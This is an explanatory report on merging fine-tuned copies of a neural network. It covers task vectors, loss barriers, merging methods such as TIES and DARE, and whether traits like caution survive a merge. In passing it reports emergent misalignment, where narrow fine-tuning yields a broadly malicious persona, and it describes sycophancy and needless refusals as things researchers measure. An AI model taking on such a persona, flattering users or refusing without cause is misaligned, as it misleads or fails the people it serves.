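# Merging separately trained copies of a model: what happens to their learned dispositions

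## What is merged when copies of a model are merged?

Model merging combines several trained neural networks into one by doing arithmetic on their parameters, the numbers each network learned in training. Crisostomi (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Model Merging*, stresses that this needs no further training data and little or no optimization. Wolfe, in a survey for practitioners also titled *Model Merging*, traces the idea to the mid-1990s, when researchers found that averaging the parameters of several simple networks worked about as well as averaging their outputs. Averaging outputs, called ensembling, requires storing every network and running them all for each question. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* that a merge leaves only one network to run.

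Most of this work aims to combine skills, for example by merging a network that is good at chemistry with one that is good at Portuguese to get a network that is good at both. A different question is what happens to the habits and preferences that identical copies of one model each pick up through different experience when those copies are merged.

A neural network is a very long formula, and its *weights* are the adjustable numbers in it. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. Training sets their values. A program repeatedly shows the network an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The *base model* is the trained network from which all the copies start. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a narrower set of examples or rewards, and it changes a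 copy's weights so that they no longer match the base model's.

Because a model's weights are stored in a file, a developer can copy them exactly, fine-tune the copies at the same time on different machines, and then match the results number by number. The ten-millionth weight in one copy has the same place in the formula as the ten-millionth weight in another. Nothing comparable is possible with people. Twins raised apart end up with different synapses, and nobody can read these out, let alone match them between the twins. What a person has learned reaches other people through speech, writing and example, and each of them must learn it afresh. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, compares this to heredity, noting that biology rejected Lamarck's idea that offspring inherit what their parents learned in life, but that a weight file makes such inheritance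 trivial.

Running a model many times does not produce copies in this sense, because conversations do not change its weights. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how one set of weights serves many conversations at once, on hardware spread across data centres. The model's dispositions stay the same after these conversations until somebody trains it on the transcripts.

### The arithmetic of a merge

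Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, supplied the bookkeeping that the field now uses. Write θ₀ for the weights of the base model and θ₁ for those of a fine-tuned copy. The copy's *task vector* is the difference:

τ₁ = θ₁ − θ₀

τ₁, the difference between the copy's weights and the base model's, has one number for each weight and includes every change the separate training made, intended or not. Adding τ₁ to the base model gives back the copy. Adding half of it gives a model midway between the two, and subtracting it moves the base model away from whatever the copy learned.

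With N copies, the general recipe, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACLArena*, use in this form, is the base model plus a weighted sum of task vectors:

merged model = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₙτₙ

Each λ is a *mixing weight*, the share that one parent contributes. Setting every λ to 1/N produces the plain average, because the base model then cancels out:

θ₀ + (1/N)·[(θ₁ − θ₀) + … + (θₙ − θ₀)] = (θ₁ + … + θₙ)/N

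The developer can also choose other mixing weights, which need not add up to one. Wang and colleagues describe searching for the mixing weights that score best on validation data, and giving larger ones to parents whose abilities are too weak in the merged model.

For example, suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base model and 0.80, 0.50 and 0.35 in three trained copies. Its entries in their task vectors are +0.30, 0 and −0.15. Plain averaging shrinks each change to a third of its size, so the third copy's −0.05 cancels half of the first copy's +0.10, and the merged weight is 0.55. If all three mixing weights are 1 instead, the result is 0.65. More elaborate methods discard or rescale some entries before adding them, but every version works only if the copies are closely enough related, which in practice means that they share a base model.

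An early experiment by Ilharco and colleagues suggests that simple arithmetic on a model's weights can change a tendency, and not just a skill, in an orderly way. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a small language model by present standards, on highly toxic online comments, and the share of its outputs that a classifier marked as toxic rose from 4.8% to 57%. When they subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, the share fell to 0.8%, while the model's perplexity on encyclopedia text (a measure of how badly it predicts the next word) rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random change of the same size left toxicity at 4.8%, so the effect depended on the direction of the change, at least for this one blunt tendency in this one model.

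### LoRA adapters

Many of the experiments on language models do not merge whole networks. They merge *LoRA adapters*, small sets of extra weights that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced to make fine-tuning cheap. The name stands for low-rank adaptation. A network stores most of its weights in large rectangular tables, or matrices. LoRA freezes such a matrix, W₀, and learns a correction to it as the product of two thin ones:

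W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r is very small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with r = 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is at first identical to the base model. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file that each fine-tuned version needs from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred versions that share one base model therefore take up about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes.

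The product BA is the task vector for that matrix, and the merge formula applies to it unchanged. Averaging the products of two adapters gives ½B₁A₁ + ½B₂A₂, as the formula requires. But averaging the B's and the A's separately and then multiplying gives ¼(B₁A₁ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁ + B₂A₂), which reduces each copy's own correction to a quarter and adds two cross-products that neither copy trained. "Averaging the adapters" can mean either operation, and in general the merged models differ.

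### Skills, facts and dispositions

A skill is something a model can do, such as solving an equation, and a fact is something it can report. A *disposition* is a stable tendency in how it behaves across situations, such as warmth, caution, honesty, or a preference for one kind of answer. Two models with the same skills and knowledge can have different dispositions. For example, one may tell a user that their business plan is hopeless, while the other praises a minor detail instead.

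The distinction between skills and dispositions matters for merging because different skills often apply to different questions. Few questions require both Portuguese and chemistry, for example, whereas a copy's caution or boldness affects its answers to nearly all questions. The merging literature mostly tests skills, so its successes are weak evidence about what happens when copies with different characters are merged.

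A developer also can't count on training a model's skills without changing its character. Beckmann and Butlin discuss *emergent misalignment*, the finding that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code can push it into a broadly malicious persona that shows up in unrelated conversations. Other work identifies character traits with directions in a network's internal activity. Beckmann and Butlin take these findings together as evidence that models organize their behaviour around whole dispositional profiles. If they are right, adding a task vector labelled "coding" to a model may also change its character a good deal.

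### Measuring a disposition

Finding out whether a disposition blended or faded in a merge requires measuring it, and the usual measures are not very good. The simplest is a questionnaire that asks the model to rate how well statements describe it. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about habits peculiar to language models, such as needless refusals and unrequested disclaimers, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers were very consistent but almost unrelated to behaviour. When 151 people rated free responses from the same models, the average correlation between self-description and human rating was 0.09, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For caution it was −0.14, even though the human ratings were most reliable for that trait. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as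 far less guarded than the average model, but the raters judged it slightly more guarded than average.

The wording of the questions explains part of the gap between what models report about themselves and how they behave. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models the Big Five inventory, the standard description of human personality, and found that it predicted nothing about their behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) had also found that self-reported traits rarely predict behaviour. Answers to questions about the exact behaviour being tested had a correlation of 0.40 with that behaviour, across tests of risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), when the questionnaire and test were in the same conversation and the model's earlier answers were still in its input. In separate conversations, the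 correlation collapsed for sycophancy. A merged model that scores halfway between its parents on a questionnaire may therefore have blended only their self-descriptions.

A more direct way to measure behaviour is to let the model answer freely and have a second model, the *judge*, score the answers. In the study by Contreras, judges and humans agreed moderately, at 0.51. Judges have their own biases, however. Their verbosity ratings correlated with raw word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. The choice of judge can also change which method ranks first. *Personalized Soups* (2023), which merged models trained on separate human preferences, ranked first when GPT-4 judged, but human raters preferred a method that trained a single model on several objectives at once.

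Safety researchers often measure the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. A quick way to do this is to search the answers for stock phrases of apology, but Contreras had to discard such a count because human raters judged the models that used more of these phrases to be less guarded (a correlation of −0.42). Even an accurate refusal rate means little without a matching rate for harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything scores perfectly.

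Reward scores come from a network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. They are fast and give a single number, but that number combines warmth, accuracy and length, so a gain in one can hide a loss in another. Of the four measures, free answers rated by people or by a judge checked against people deserve the most trust, but many merging experiments use less reliable measures.

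### Three caregivers

The idea of raising a machine goes back to Alan Turing. *Formal Raising* (2026) recalls that he distinguished three contributors to an adult mind, its initial state, its education and its other experience, and asked why one should program the adult directly when one could build a child-like program and educate it. Merging adds an option that human parents don't have. Suppose a developer makes three copies of one such learner and gives each a different caregiver during its formative training. The first caregiver is strict, with many rules and a penalty for every breach. The second is warm and permissive, with almost no rules. The third is inconsistent and punishes behavior that earned praise the day before. The developer wants to end up with a single learner that has benefited from all three.

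The base model is the initial state, and the three task vectors record three educations. A plain average adds a third of each task vector to the base model, but the result may not profit from all three educations. It might be moderately strict about everything, which none of the caregivers taught. The developer would presumably prefer a learner that holds firm where firmness served it well, explores where freedom did, and has learned from the third upbringing that authorities can be unreliable. The central question is how far arithmetic on weights can achieve this. The answer depends on which dispositions blend, fade, clash or survive intact, and on whether the resulting values are coherent. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, has raised a version of this question about copies that go off to learn and then return.

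No published experiment appears to have merged copies raised in this way, though some have tried parts of the set-up. In *Simulating Family Conversations using LLMs* (2024), models play permissive and uninvolved parents by following written instructions, which change no weights and so leave nothing to merge. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained language models on individual children's conversations with their caregivers, and *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (2026) studies caregivers' responses as a training signal, but both are about language, not values. Gilestro trained three lineages from one base model and merged them repeatedly over six generations, but scored them on tasks with right and wrong answers.

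*Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most closely related experiment, in which different people shaped different copies of a model. Each participant worked with an AI agent on 20 tasks, either writing abstracts for scientific papers or drawing charts, and the corrections were used to train that person's own LoRA adapter. The researchers then averaged the adapters within each field. On criteria specific to individual participants, the merged agent beat the unadapted one by 3.2% in writing and 1.8% in charts. On criteria that most participants shared, it gained nothing in writing and 3.6% in charts. Averaging therefore preserved some of the adaptation to individuals, but not much. Agents adapted to one person had gained 9.4% in writing and 13.8% in charts on personal criteria, although that test used different participants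 and tasks and included live feedback. The criteria also concerned preferences, such as whether an abstract should enumerate its points, rather than values.

The evidence on character has to come from models that researchers fine-tuned towards a trait, a preference or a habit of refusal, and then merged. Training on a batch of warm or cautious answers is a limited way to form a character, so any conclusion about the three caregivers is an extrapolation.

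## Why can separately trained copies be averaged at all?

It is surprising that averaging two networks can work. If a network's output were a plain weighted sum of its inputs, averaging two networks' weights would exactly average their outputs. But a neural network multiplies the weights of one layer by those of the next and applies a non-linear function in between, so the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that the midpoint between two good networks is also good.

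A network with four weights is enough to show how badly an average can turn out. It has two hidden units. Each multiplies the input x by a weight and applies a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The output is a weighted sum of the two units. Let network A have input weights 1 and −1 and output weights 1 and −1:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x

Given 3, network A's units produce 3 and 0, and it outputs 3. Given −3, they produce 0 and 3, and it outputs −3. Network B is the same network with its two units swapped, so its input weights and output weights are both −1 and 1. It also computes f(x) = x. In the average of A and B, all four weights are zero, so the output is always 0. A fraction t of the way from A to B, the network computes (1 − 2t)²x, so a quarter of the way along it has already lost three quarters of its output.

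The usual measure of this damage is the *loss barrier*. Loss is the error that training tries to reduce, and the barrier is the highest loss on the straight line between two networks, minus the average loss of the two:

barrier = max over t of L((1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B) − ½[L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)]

Two networks with a barrier of about zero are *linearly mode connected*, which means that every network on the line between them also works. A and B both have zero loss, but the barrier between them is as high as the loss of a network that always outputs 0.

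### Matching the units

Averaging A and B fails because B's first unit does the same job as A's second. The order of units within a layer is arbitrary, since swapping two units along with all their connections doesn't change the network's output. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts about 10^55,109 such reorderings for ResNet-50, a common image network. Two networks that start from different random weights will almost certainly end up with different orders, even if they learn the same function.

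The remedy is to reorder one network's units before averaging. In the small example, swapping B's units back turns B into A, so their average is also A. For real networks, Ainsworth and colleagues offer three ways to find a good reordering. The first runs the same data through both networks and pairs the units that respond alike. The second uses no data. It pairs units with similar weights, one layer at a time while holding the other layers fixed, and repeats until the pairings stop changing, which usually takes between a few seconds and a few minutes. The third, which works best but takes far more computation, uses training to search for the reordering that gives the averaged network the lowest loss.

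Matching removed the barrier completely for networks that recognize handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it did so only for networks with many units per layer. On the much larger ImageNet collection, it lowered the barrier by 67%. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed networks that no reordering can connect, so the method depends on the kind of solution that ordinary training finds. They also tested merging networks trained on different data. They gave one network 20% of the examples from half of the classes in a photograph collection and 80% from the other half, and gave a second network the rest. After matching, the merged network had a lower test loss than either original network but not a higher accuracy, and it performed worse than a network trained on all the data.

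*A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists changes besides reordering that leave a network's output intact, such as rescaling the weights that feed certain normalization layers.

Copies of one base model rarely need any of this. Crisostomi attributes the ease of merging them partly to pretraining, which has already fixed the configuration of the neurons. The seventh unit in each copy, for example, began as the same unit in the base model, and modest fine-tuning adjusts its function without moving that function to a different unit.

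An older experiment shows how much training two copies need to share before they are trained separately. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained an image network partway, made two copies, and finished training each on the same data in a different random order. They measured the error at 30 points on the line between the two copies' weights. When the copies were made at the start, with identical random weights, the error between them rose to the level of random guessing in every network but the smallest. When the copies were made late enough in training, the error no longer rose. The shared portion had to be 3% of training for a small network on CIFAR-10 and 20% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

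Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart, which might have explained the result. Frankle and colleagues therefore repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with a full-length training run after each split, and the barriers hardly changed. The barriers depended instead on the state of the network when the copies split. Fine-tuned copies of a language model split after pretraining, which makes them much better candidates for averaging, although they usually train on different data rather than the same data in a different order.

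### The local argument

A shared order of units removes one obstacle, but it does not yet explain why the midpoint should behave well. The explanation comes from looking at small changes. Take one fixed question and let f(θ) be some number in the network's output, such as its score for beginning the answer with a word of reassurance. Near the base model's weights θ₀, a change τ in the weights alters that score by approximately

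f(θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(θ₀) + g·τ + ½τᵀHτ

The gradient, g, lists how much the score changes when each weight changes a little. The curvature matrix, H, lists how those effects change as the weights change. If τ is small, the last term is much smaller than the middle one. Without the last term, the score is linear in the weights, so the averaged network's score equals the average of its parents' scores. If one copy's training raised the score for reassurance by 2 points and the other's left it unchanged, the merged model's score rises by 1 point.

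The last term gives the size of the error. The average of the parents' outputs contains ¼(τ_AᵀHτ_A + τ_BᵀHτ_B), while the output of the averaged network contains ⅛(τ_A + τ_B)ᵀH(τ_A + τ_B). Subtracting the second from the first leaves

average of outputs − output of average ≈ ⅛(θ_A − θ_B)ᵀH(θ_A − θ_B)

For example, a network with a single unit and no ReLU computes f(x) = v·w·x. In the base model, v = w = 1. One copy raises v to 1.2 and the other raises w to 1.2, so both output 1.2x. Their average has v = w = 1.1 and outputs 1.21x, an error of 0.01x. If the copies had instead raised those weights to 3, both would output 3x and their average would output 4x, an error of x. Making the changes ten times larger makes the error a hundred times larger.

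The formula shows that the gap is small when the parents are close together and the output curves little in the direction in which they differ. Halving the distance between the parents cuts the gap to a quarter. Changes that both parents share cancel out, so only their differences matter. Wider networks help reduce the effect of curvature, and for an infinitely wide network, under standard assumptions, the linear approximation is exact throughout training. A short fine-tuning run with a low learning rate (the size of each adjustment) usually keeps the parents close together. Long or aggressive training does not, and the approximation is then of little use to a developer.

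The argument implies only that the merged model answers like an average of its parents, which isn't useful unless the average of two answers is itself a good answer. If one parent confidently answers "yes" and the other confidently answers "no", the merged model may be unsure.

### Model soups

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, turned this into a practical technique. Developers normally fine-tune a model many times with different settings and keep only the best version. Wortsman and colleagues averaged the versions instead. They fine-tuned CLIP, an image model pretrained on captioned pictures, on ImageNet 72 times, with random learning rates, training lengths and other settings.

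The best single model classified 80.38% of the test images correctly, and the plain average of all 72 did slightly worse, at 79.97%. A "greedy soup" of five models reached 81.03%. This method starts from the best model and tries adding each of the others in turn, keeping a model only if accuracy on held-out images does not fall. On five harder test sets, which included sketches and other unusual images, the plain average of all 72 did better than the best single model, with a mean score of 51.45% against 47.83%.

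These numbers also allow a rough check of the local argument. When Wortsman and colleagues averaged the models' outputs instead of their weights, accuracy was 81.19% on ImageNet and 50.77% on the harder sets. Averaging the weights was therefore 1.2 points worse on ImageNet and 0.7 points better on the harder sets, so the gap was modest for these models. They also derived a similar approximation for the loss, with the same factor of one eighth at the midpoint. Except at the highest learning rate, it predicted well which pairs would do better with averaged weights than with averaged outputs. They found barriers mainly between models fine-tuned at high learning rates, as one would expect if those models had moved far from the base.

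With a much larger image model, a greedy soup of 14 of 58 versions reached 90.94%, then a record, compared with 90.72% for the version researchers would normally have kept. Gains on language were smaller, ranging from 0 to 1.4 points across four text-classification tasks for BERT and T5, two early language models.

The models in a soup, however, are all trained on the same task, with the same standard for a good answer. They differ mainly through accidents of training, which averaging tends to smooth out. But when copies have been trained to have different characters, the differences between them are deliberate.

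### Networks that merge without being linear

The local argument suggests that merging works because fine-tuning changes the weights too little to leave the region where a network is nearly linear. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested that explanation and found it insufficient. They fine-tuned CLIP models separately on eight image tasks, such as reading road signs and classifying satellite photographs, then used the fine-tuned weights in a linear approximation of the network instead of the network itself. This would have made little difference if fine-tuning had stayed in the linear region, but accuracy dropped substantially.

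In the smallest model, adding all eight task vectors to the base raised average accuracy from 48.4% to 71.4%. A linear approximation of the network with the same weights reached only 57.1%, so merging relies on more than the linear part of the network.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues use the term *weight disentanglement* for the property that each task vector changes a network's output only on that task's own inputs. The network then need not be linear, because only one task vector affects the output on any given input. They found the property near the base model's weights but not in randomly initialized networks, so it comes from pretraining, and it weakened as they scaled the task vectors up. Training the network's linear approximation from the start strengthened the property and raised the merged accuracy from 71.4% to 76.5%. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored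 Approximate Curvature* (2026) builds on this with a training penalty that discourages a task vector from affecting other tasks.

This explanation hardly applies to dispositions, because disentanglement requires each task to have its own inputs, and a cautious copy and a bold copy have changed their answers to the same questions. That leaves only the local argument, which predicts a blend only if the copies have not moved far apart.

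Some changes also survive merging better than others. In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained 639 LoRA adapters for a small language model, each of which corrected one factual error. They merged each adapter repeatedly with random sets of others and counted how often the correction survived. Corrections survived more often when the base model had already given the right answer nearly as much probability as the wrong answer it preferred. Eighty-one adapters for whole tasks followed the same pattern. The size of the weight change predicted survival poorly overall, although the task adapters that merged worst had distinctly larger changes than the rest.

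Rahamim and colleagues concluded that mergeability depends mainly on the individual change, because the most robust corrections survived whatever they were merged with. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues dispute this in *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026), noting that the evidence comes only from LoRA adapters and mostly from one merging method. They merged all 190 pairs of 20 fine-tuned image models with five methods and tried to predict the results from 28 measurements of each pair. Their predictions had correlations of 0.45 to 0.70 with the merged models' accuracy, but the useful measurements differed from method to method. The most consistent predictor was whether the two parent models' gradients agreed, which roughly means that further training would push both models the same way.

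The two studies can be reconciled, since a robust change can survive merging with many different copies, while a fragile one's survival depends on which copies it is merged with. If the results extend to character, which neither study tested, a trait that the base model already partly displays should survive a merge better than one that conflicts with its existing tendencies. Two traits should also merge more easily if training for one does not work against the other.

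### Same data, different rules

The evidence so far suggests that copies of one base model are safe to average if their training was gentle. The main counterexample comes from *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), which examined 100 copies of BERT that earlier researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and used the same training data. They differed only in the order of the examples and in the random starting weights of the small final layer that outputs the judgment.

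A model can do well at this task by using a shortcut. In ordinary examples, a second sentence that reuses the words of the first usually does follow from it, so a model may learn to answer yes whenever the words overlap, without using information about who did what to whom. Such a model will accept that "the judge thanked the lawyer" follows from "the lawyer thanked the judge." The HANS diagnostic test consists of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts of this kind.

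Juneja and colleagues evaluated the networks on the line between each pair of copies, using ordinary questions, not the trick ones. They scored each pair by the highest barrier on any stretch of the line, then used a clustering algorithm to group the copies by these scores, which produced two groups. Copies within a group were mostly well connected, but loss rose on the lines between the groups, and merged models on this barrier were less accurate at the ordinary task than the copies they were made from.

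| | Larger group | Smaller group (12 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary questions | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Accuracy on trick questions with overlapping words | 30.1% | 9.6% |

The groups were almost equally good at the task they had trained on, but they had learned different rules. The smaller group treated a sentence roughly as an unordered bag of words. The larger group was more sensitive to grammar, but it still got most of the trick questions wrong and was more prone to a different shortcut based on grammatical phrases.

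Two natural explanations for the barrier failed. The first is that the units had ended up in a different order. But when Juneja and colleagues applied the matching method from *Git Re-Basin* within each of BERT's attention heads, the best match it found was to leave the units where they were, though it may have missed a better reordering. The second is that the smaller group had not finished learning. In a second set of 100 copies, trained to recognize duplicate questions, some copies near the boundary did drift into the larger group as training continued, but those deeper inside either group became more firmly settled there. The rule each copy follows seems to have been set fairly early.

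This matters for dispositions because a rule such as "trust overlapping words" is more like a disposition than a skill. Both groups could do the task, but they differed in a habit that governed a whole class of answers. An evaluation on familiar questions would have shown a difference of only half a percentage point, giving a developer little reason to expect trouble in a merge. If the order of the examples and the starting values of one small layer can produce such a split, three copies with a strict, a permissive and an inconsistent caregiver could split too, even if their lessons didn't directly contradict each other.

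It is less clear how often this happens in stronger models. RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but longer pretraining, did better on the trick questions, and its copies formed no clear groups, although the barriers between them were of similar size. Among 48 copies of BERT trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical, only one was separated from the others, and it generalized best to sentences from new sources. The barriers shrank greatly when researchers trained the new final layer by itself before training the rest of the network. Today's chat models usually keep their existing final layer during fine-tuning, which removes one source of the split. The distance between copies separated the groups almost as clearly as the barriers did, and Juneja and colleagues could not rule out that distance was the more basic cause.

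Such splits also occur in image models. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) trained CLIP models to judge whether two shapes were the same, with five runs of each set-up that differed only in how the training examples were ordered and grouped. On unfamiliar kinds of shapes, one of the five runs did badly in one set-up and two did badly in another, while the rest of the runs in those set-ups did well. This supports the claim that chance differences in order can decide which rule a copy learns, but the experiment involved no merging, so it didn't test whether a barrier then separates the copies.

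More recent work assigns a larger role to pretraining. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compared hundreds of networks that differed in the random seed of their pretraining. Even among 266 networks stopped at the same pretraining loss, scores for generalization after fine-tuning ranged from 0.078 to 0.453. Copies of one base model share a single pretraining run, which should make them more alike than independently pretrained networks, though copies of BERT still differ from one another.

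A developer can test for a barrier with little compute by evaluating a few points on the line between two copies before merging them. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) shows that if two models are not linearly connected, they rely on different mechanisms for their predictions. But finding no barrier doesn't show that two copies are alike, because copies with quite different characters may have no barrier between them on ordinary questions. Every mixture of the two will then work, but the developer still has to measure how warm or cautious each mixture is.

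## How do merging methods decide what to keep?

Even when copies merge without a barrier, the developer has to choose a rule for combining their task vectors. The choice matters wherever the copies' changes to a weight conflict, or only one copy changed it. The table shows an example with three copies and four weights. The first three rows are the copies' task vectors, and the other rows are the changes each method would make to the base model.

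| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Copy B | 6 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| Copy C | 6 | −5 | 9 | 0 |
| Average | 6 | −1.67 | 3 | 0 |
| Sum | 18 | −5 | 9 | 0 |
| TIES, no trimming | 6 | −3.5 | 9 | 0 |
| TIES, keeping half of each vector | 6 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Iso-C | 9 | −7 | 7 | 9 |
| RAM | 6 | −1.67 | 9 | 0 |
| RAM+ | 6 | −1.67 | 10.8 | 0 |

The copies' changes agree on weight 1 and conflict on weight 2. Only C changed weight 3, and A and B made equal and opposite changes to weight 4.

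### Averaging and summing

Averaging preserves the agreed change of 6 exactly. On weight 2, it gives −1.67, which moves the merged model away from what A learned. On weight 4, A's and B's changes cancel, so the merged model keeps the base model's value.

Weight 3 shows *dilution*. No copy opposed C's change, but averaging 9 with two zeros leaves only 3. In general, a change τ that only one of N copies carries shrinks to

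(τ + 0 + … + 0)/N = τ/N

With ten copies, a tenth of the change to the weight survives, though not necessarily a tenth of the behaviour that depends on it.

Summing the task vectors keeps the lone 9 at full size, but it triples the change that all three copies share. Task arithmetic therefore multiplies the sum by a single scaling factor. In the example, a factor of 1/3 is right for weight 1 and a factor of 1 is right for weight 3, so no single factor suits both.

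Summing does have a theoretical justification. Crisostomi considers copies that each take one step of gradient descent on all their own data, with step size η. Each task vector is then −η times the gradient of that copy's loss at the base model, so

θ₀ + α(τ₁ + … + τₙ) = θ₀ − αη∇(L₁ + … + Lₙ)

The right-hand side is exactly one step of joint training with step size αη. After the first step, merging and joint training diverge by an amount that depends on the curvature of the losses. The tripled change to weight 1 shows one way this can happen. In joint training, the weight stops moving once the model has learned a shared lesson, because the error is gone. When three copies train separately, each learns the full lesson, so adding their changes together moves the weight three times as far.

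### TIES

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-MERGING*, blamed poor merges on two kinds of interference. Many of a copy's changes are small and do little for its own task, but they water down another copy's important changes. Copies also push the same weight in opposite directions. TIES deals with both problems in three steps:

1. Trim. In each task vector, keep the largest entries, typically the top 20%, and set the rest to zero.
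2. Elect a sign. For each weight, add up the remaining entries and take the sign of the total.
3. Merge. Average only the entries that have this sign, ignoring zeros.

The developer then scales the result and adds it to the base model.

Without trimming, the total for weight 2 is 2 − 2 − 5 = −5, so the elected sign is negative. TIES averages −2 and −5 to get −3.5 and discards A's change. On weight 3 it keeps the full 9, because it leaves zeros out of the average.

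Trimming can remove the largest change any copy made to a weight, because TIES compares each change only with the same copy's other changes. Suppose it keeps half the entries in each vector. C's −5 is the largest change to weight 2, but C's changes to two other weights were larger, so TIES drops the −5. A's 2 and B's −2 then cancel, and weight 2 stays where it was. A copy that learned a lot of chemistry and a little patience could lose the patience this way, if the patience depended on smaller changes.

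Yadav and colleagues found good evidence that large changes matter most for task scores. Across eleven language tasks, keeping only the largest 20% of changes in each task vector worked about as well as keeping them all. Reversing the signs of the largest changes severely lowered scores, while reversing the rest had little effect.

On the same tasks, TIES scored 66.4, against 58.0 for averaging and 63.9 for task arithmetic. The separate copies scored 71.4 on their own tasks, and a jointly trained model scored 73.1. When Yadav and colleagues replaced the elected signs with the signs of the jointly trained model's changes, TIES reached 72.0. Wrong signs therefore account for more than four fifths of the gap between TIES and joint training. A developer who had the jointly trained model's signs would not need to merge, but the result suggests that adding up the copies' changes is an unreliable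 way to resolve conflicts between them.

### Dropping changes at random

DARE, short for Drop And REscale, randomly removes a share p of each task vector's entries and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). Crisostomi gives typical values of p between 0.9 and 0.99. With p = 0.9, an entry of 9 becomes 0 nine times out of ten and 90 otherwise, so its average is still 9. Two copies both keep their change to the same weight only 1% of the time, so their changes rarely collide. The developer then combines the vectors using task arithmetic or TIES.

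The method makes no sense for just four weights, because the result would be mostly luck. In a network with billions of weights, the random errors largely cancel out if the original changes are small. Crisostomi notes that performance collapses when fine-tuning has changed the model heavily.

DARE's rescaling compensates only for the entries it drops. If the developer then averages the thinned-out vectors, the other copies' zeros still dilute C's lone change, which contributes 3 on average.

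### Whole directions instead of single weights

Singular-vector methods work on a whole matrix of changes at once. Any matrix Δ is a sum of simple patterns:

Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each pattern maps one direction in the layer's input to one direction in its output, and the pattern's *singular value* σ measures its strength. When a developer adds several task vectors, a few strong patterns usually dominate the sum, and what one copy learned may remain only in the weak ones.

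Iso-C, a method from *No Task Left Behind* (2025), replaces the singular values of the summed changes with their average. In the example, the sum can be written as a matrix with 18 and −5 in the top row and 9 and 0 in the bottom row. Its singular values are about 20.6 and 2.2, with an average of 11.4. Using 11.4 for both gives changes of 9, −7, 7 and 9. Weight 4 now changes by 9, even though A's and B's changes to it cancelled out and C didn't change it.

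Iso-C makes the weak pattern five times as strong. This helps if the pattern contains a neglected skill but hurts if it is noise. A four-weight example exaggerates the effect because a real layer has hundreds or thousands of patterns.

Related methods ensure that the merged model includes patterns from every copy. TSV-Merge, which Crisostomi's thesis covers, takes the strongest patterns from each copy and adjusts them to overlap as little as possible. Iso-CTS, also from *No Task Left Behind*, combines patterns that the copies share with the same number of patterns from each copy, then evens out their strengths.

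These methods work well on carefully chosen specialists. In *Learning Not to Interfere*, Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues (2026) merged 20 copies of an image model, each trained on a different classification task. Average accuracy was 61.3% with task arithmetic, 64.2% with TIES, 76.6% with TSV-Merge and 77.7% with Iso-CTS. The separate specialists averaged 91.3%, which is 13.6 points higher than the best of these merges.

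### Changes learned by reinforcement

Researchers designed most of these methods for copies trained on example answers. In reinforcement learning, a model instead produces its own attempts, and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning makes dilution worse.

Yuan and colleagues compared three agents that other groups had trained from the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using reinforcement learning. They counted a weight as changed if it had moved by more than 0.00001. Training had changed 3.2% of the weights in the coding agent, 46.2% in the tool-use agent, and 54.3% in the memory agent, which answers questions about very long texts. The word "sparse", which Yuan and colleagues use for all these changes, fits the coding agent much better than the other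 two. Of the weights changed in each agent, the share that had not changed in either of the others was 6.3% for the coding agent, 40.8% for the tool-use agent, and 47.5% for the memory agent.

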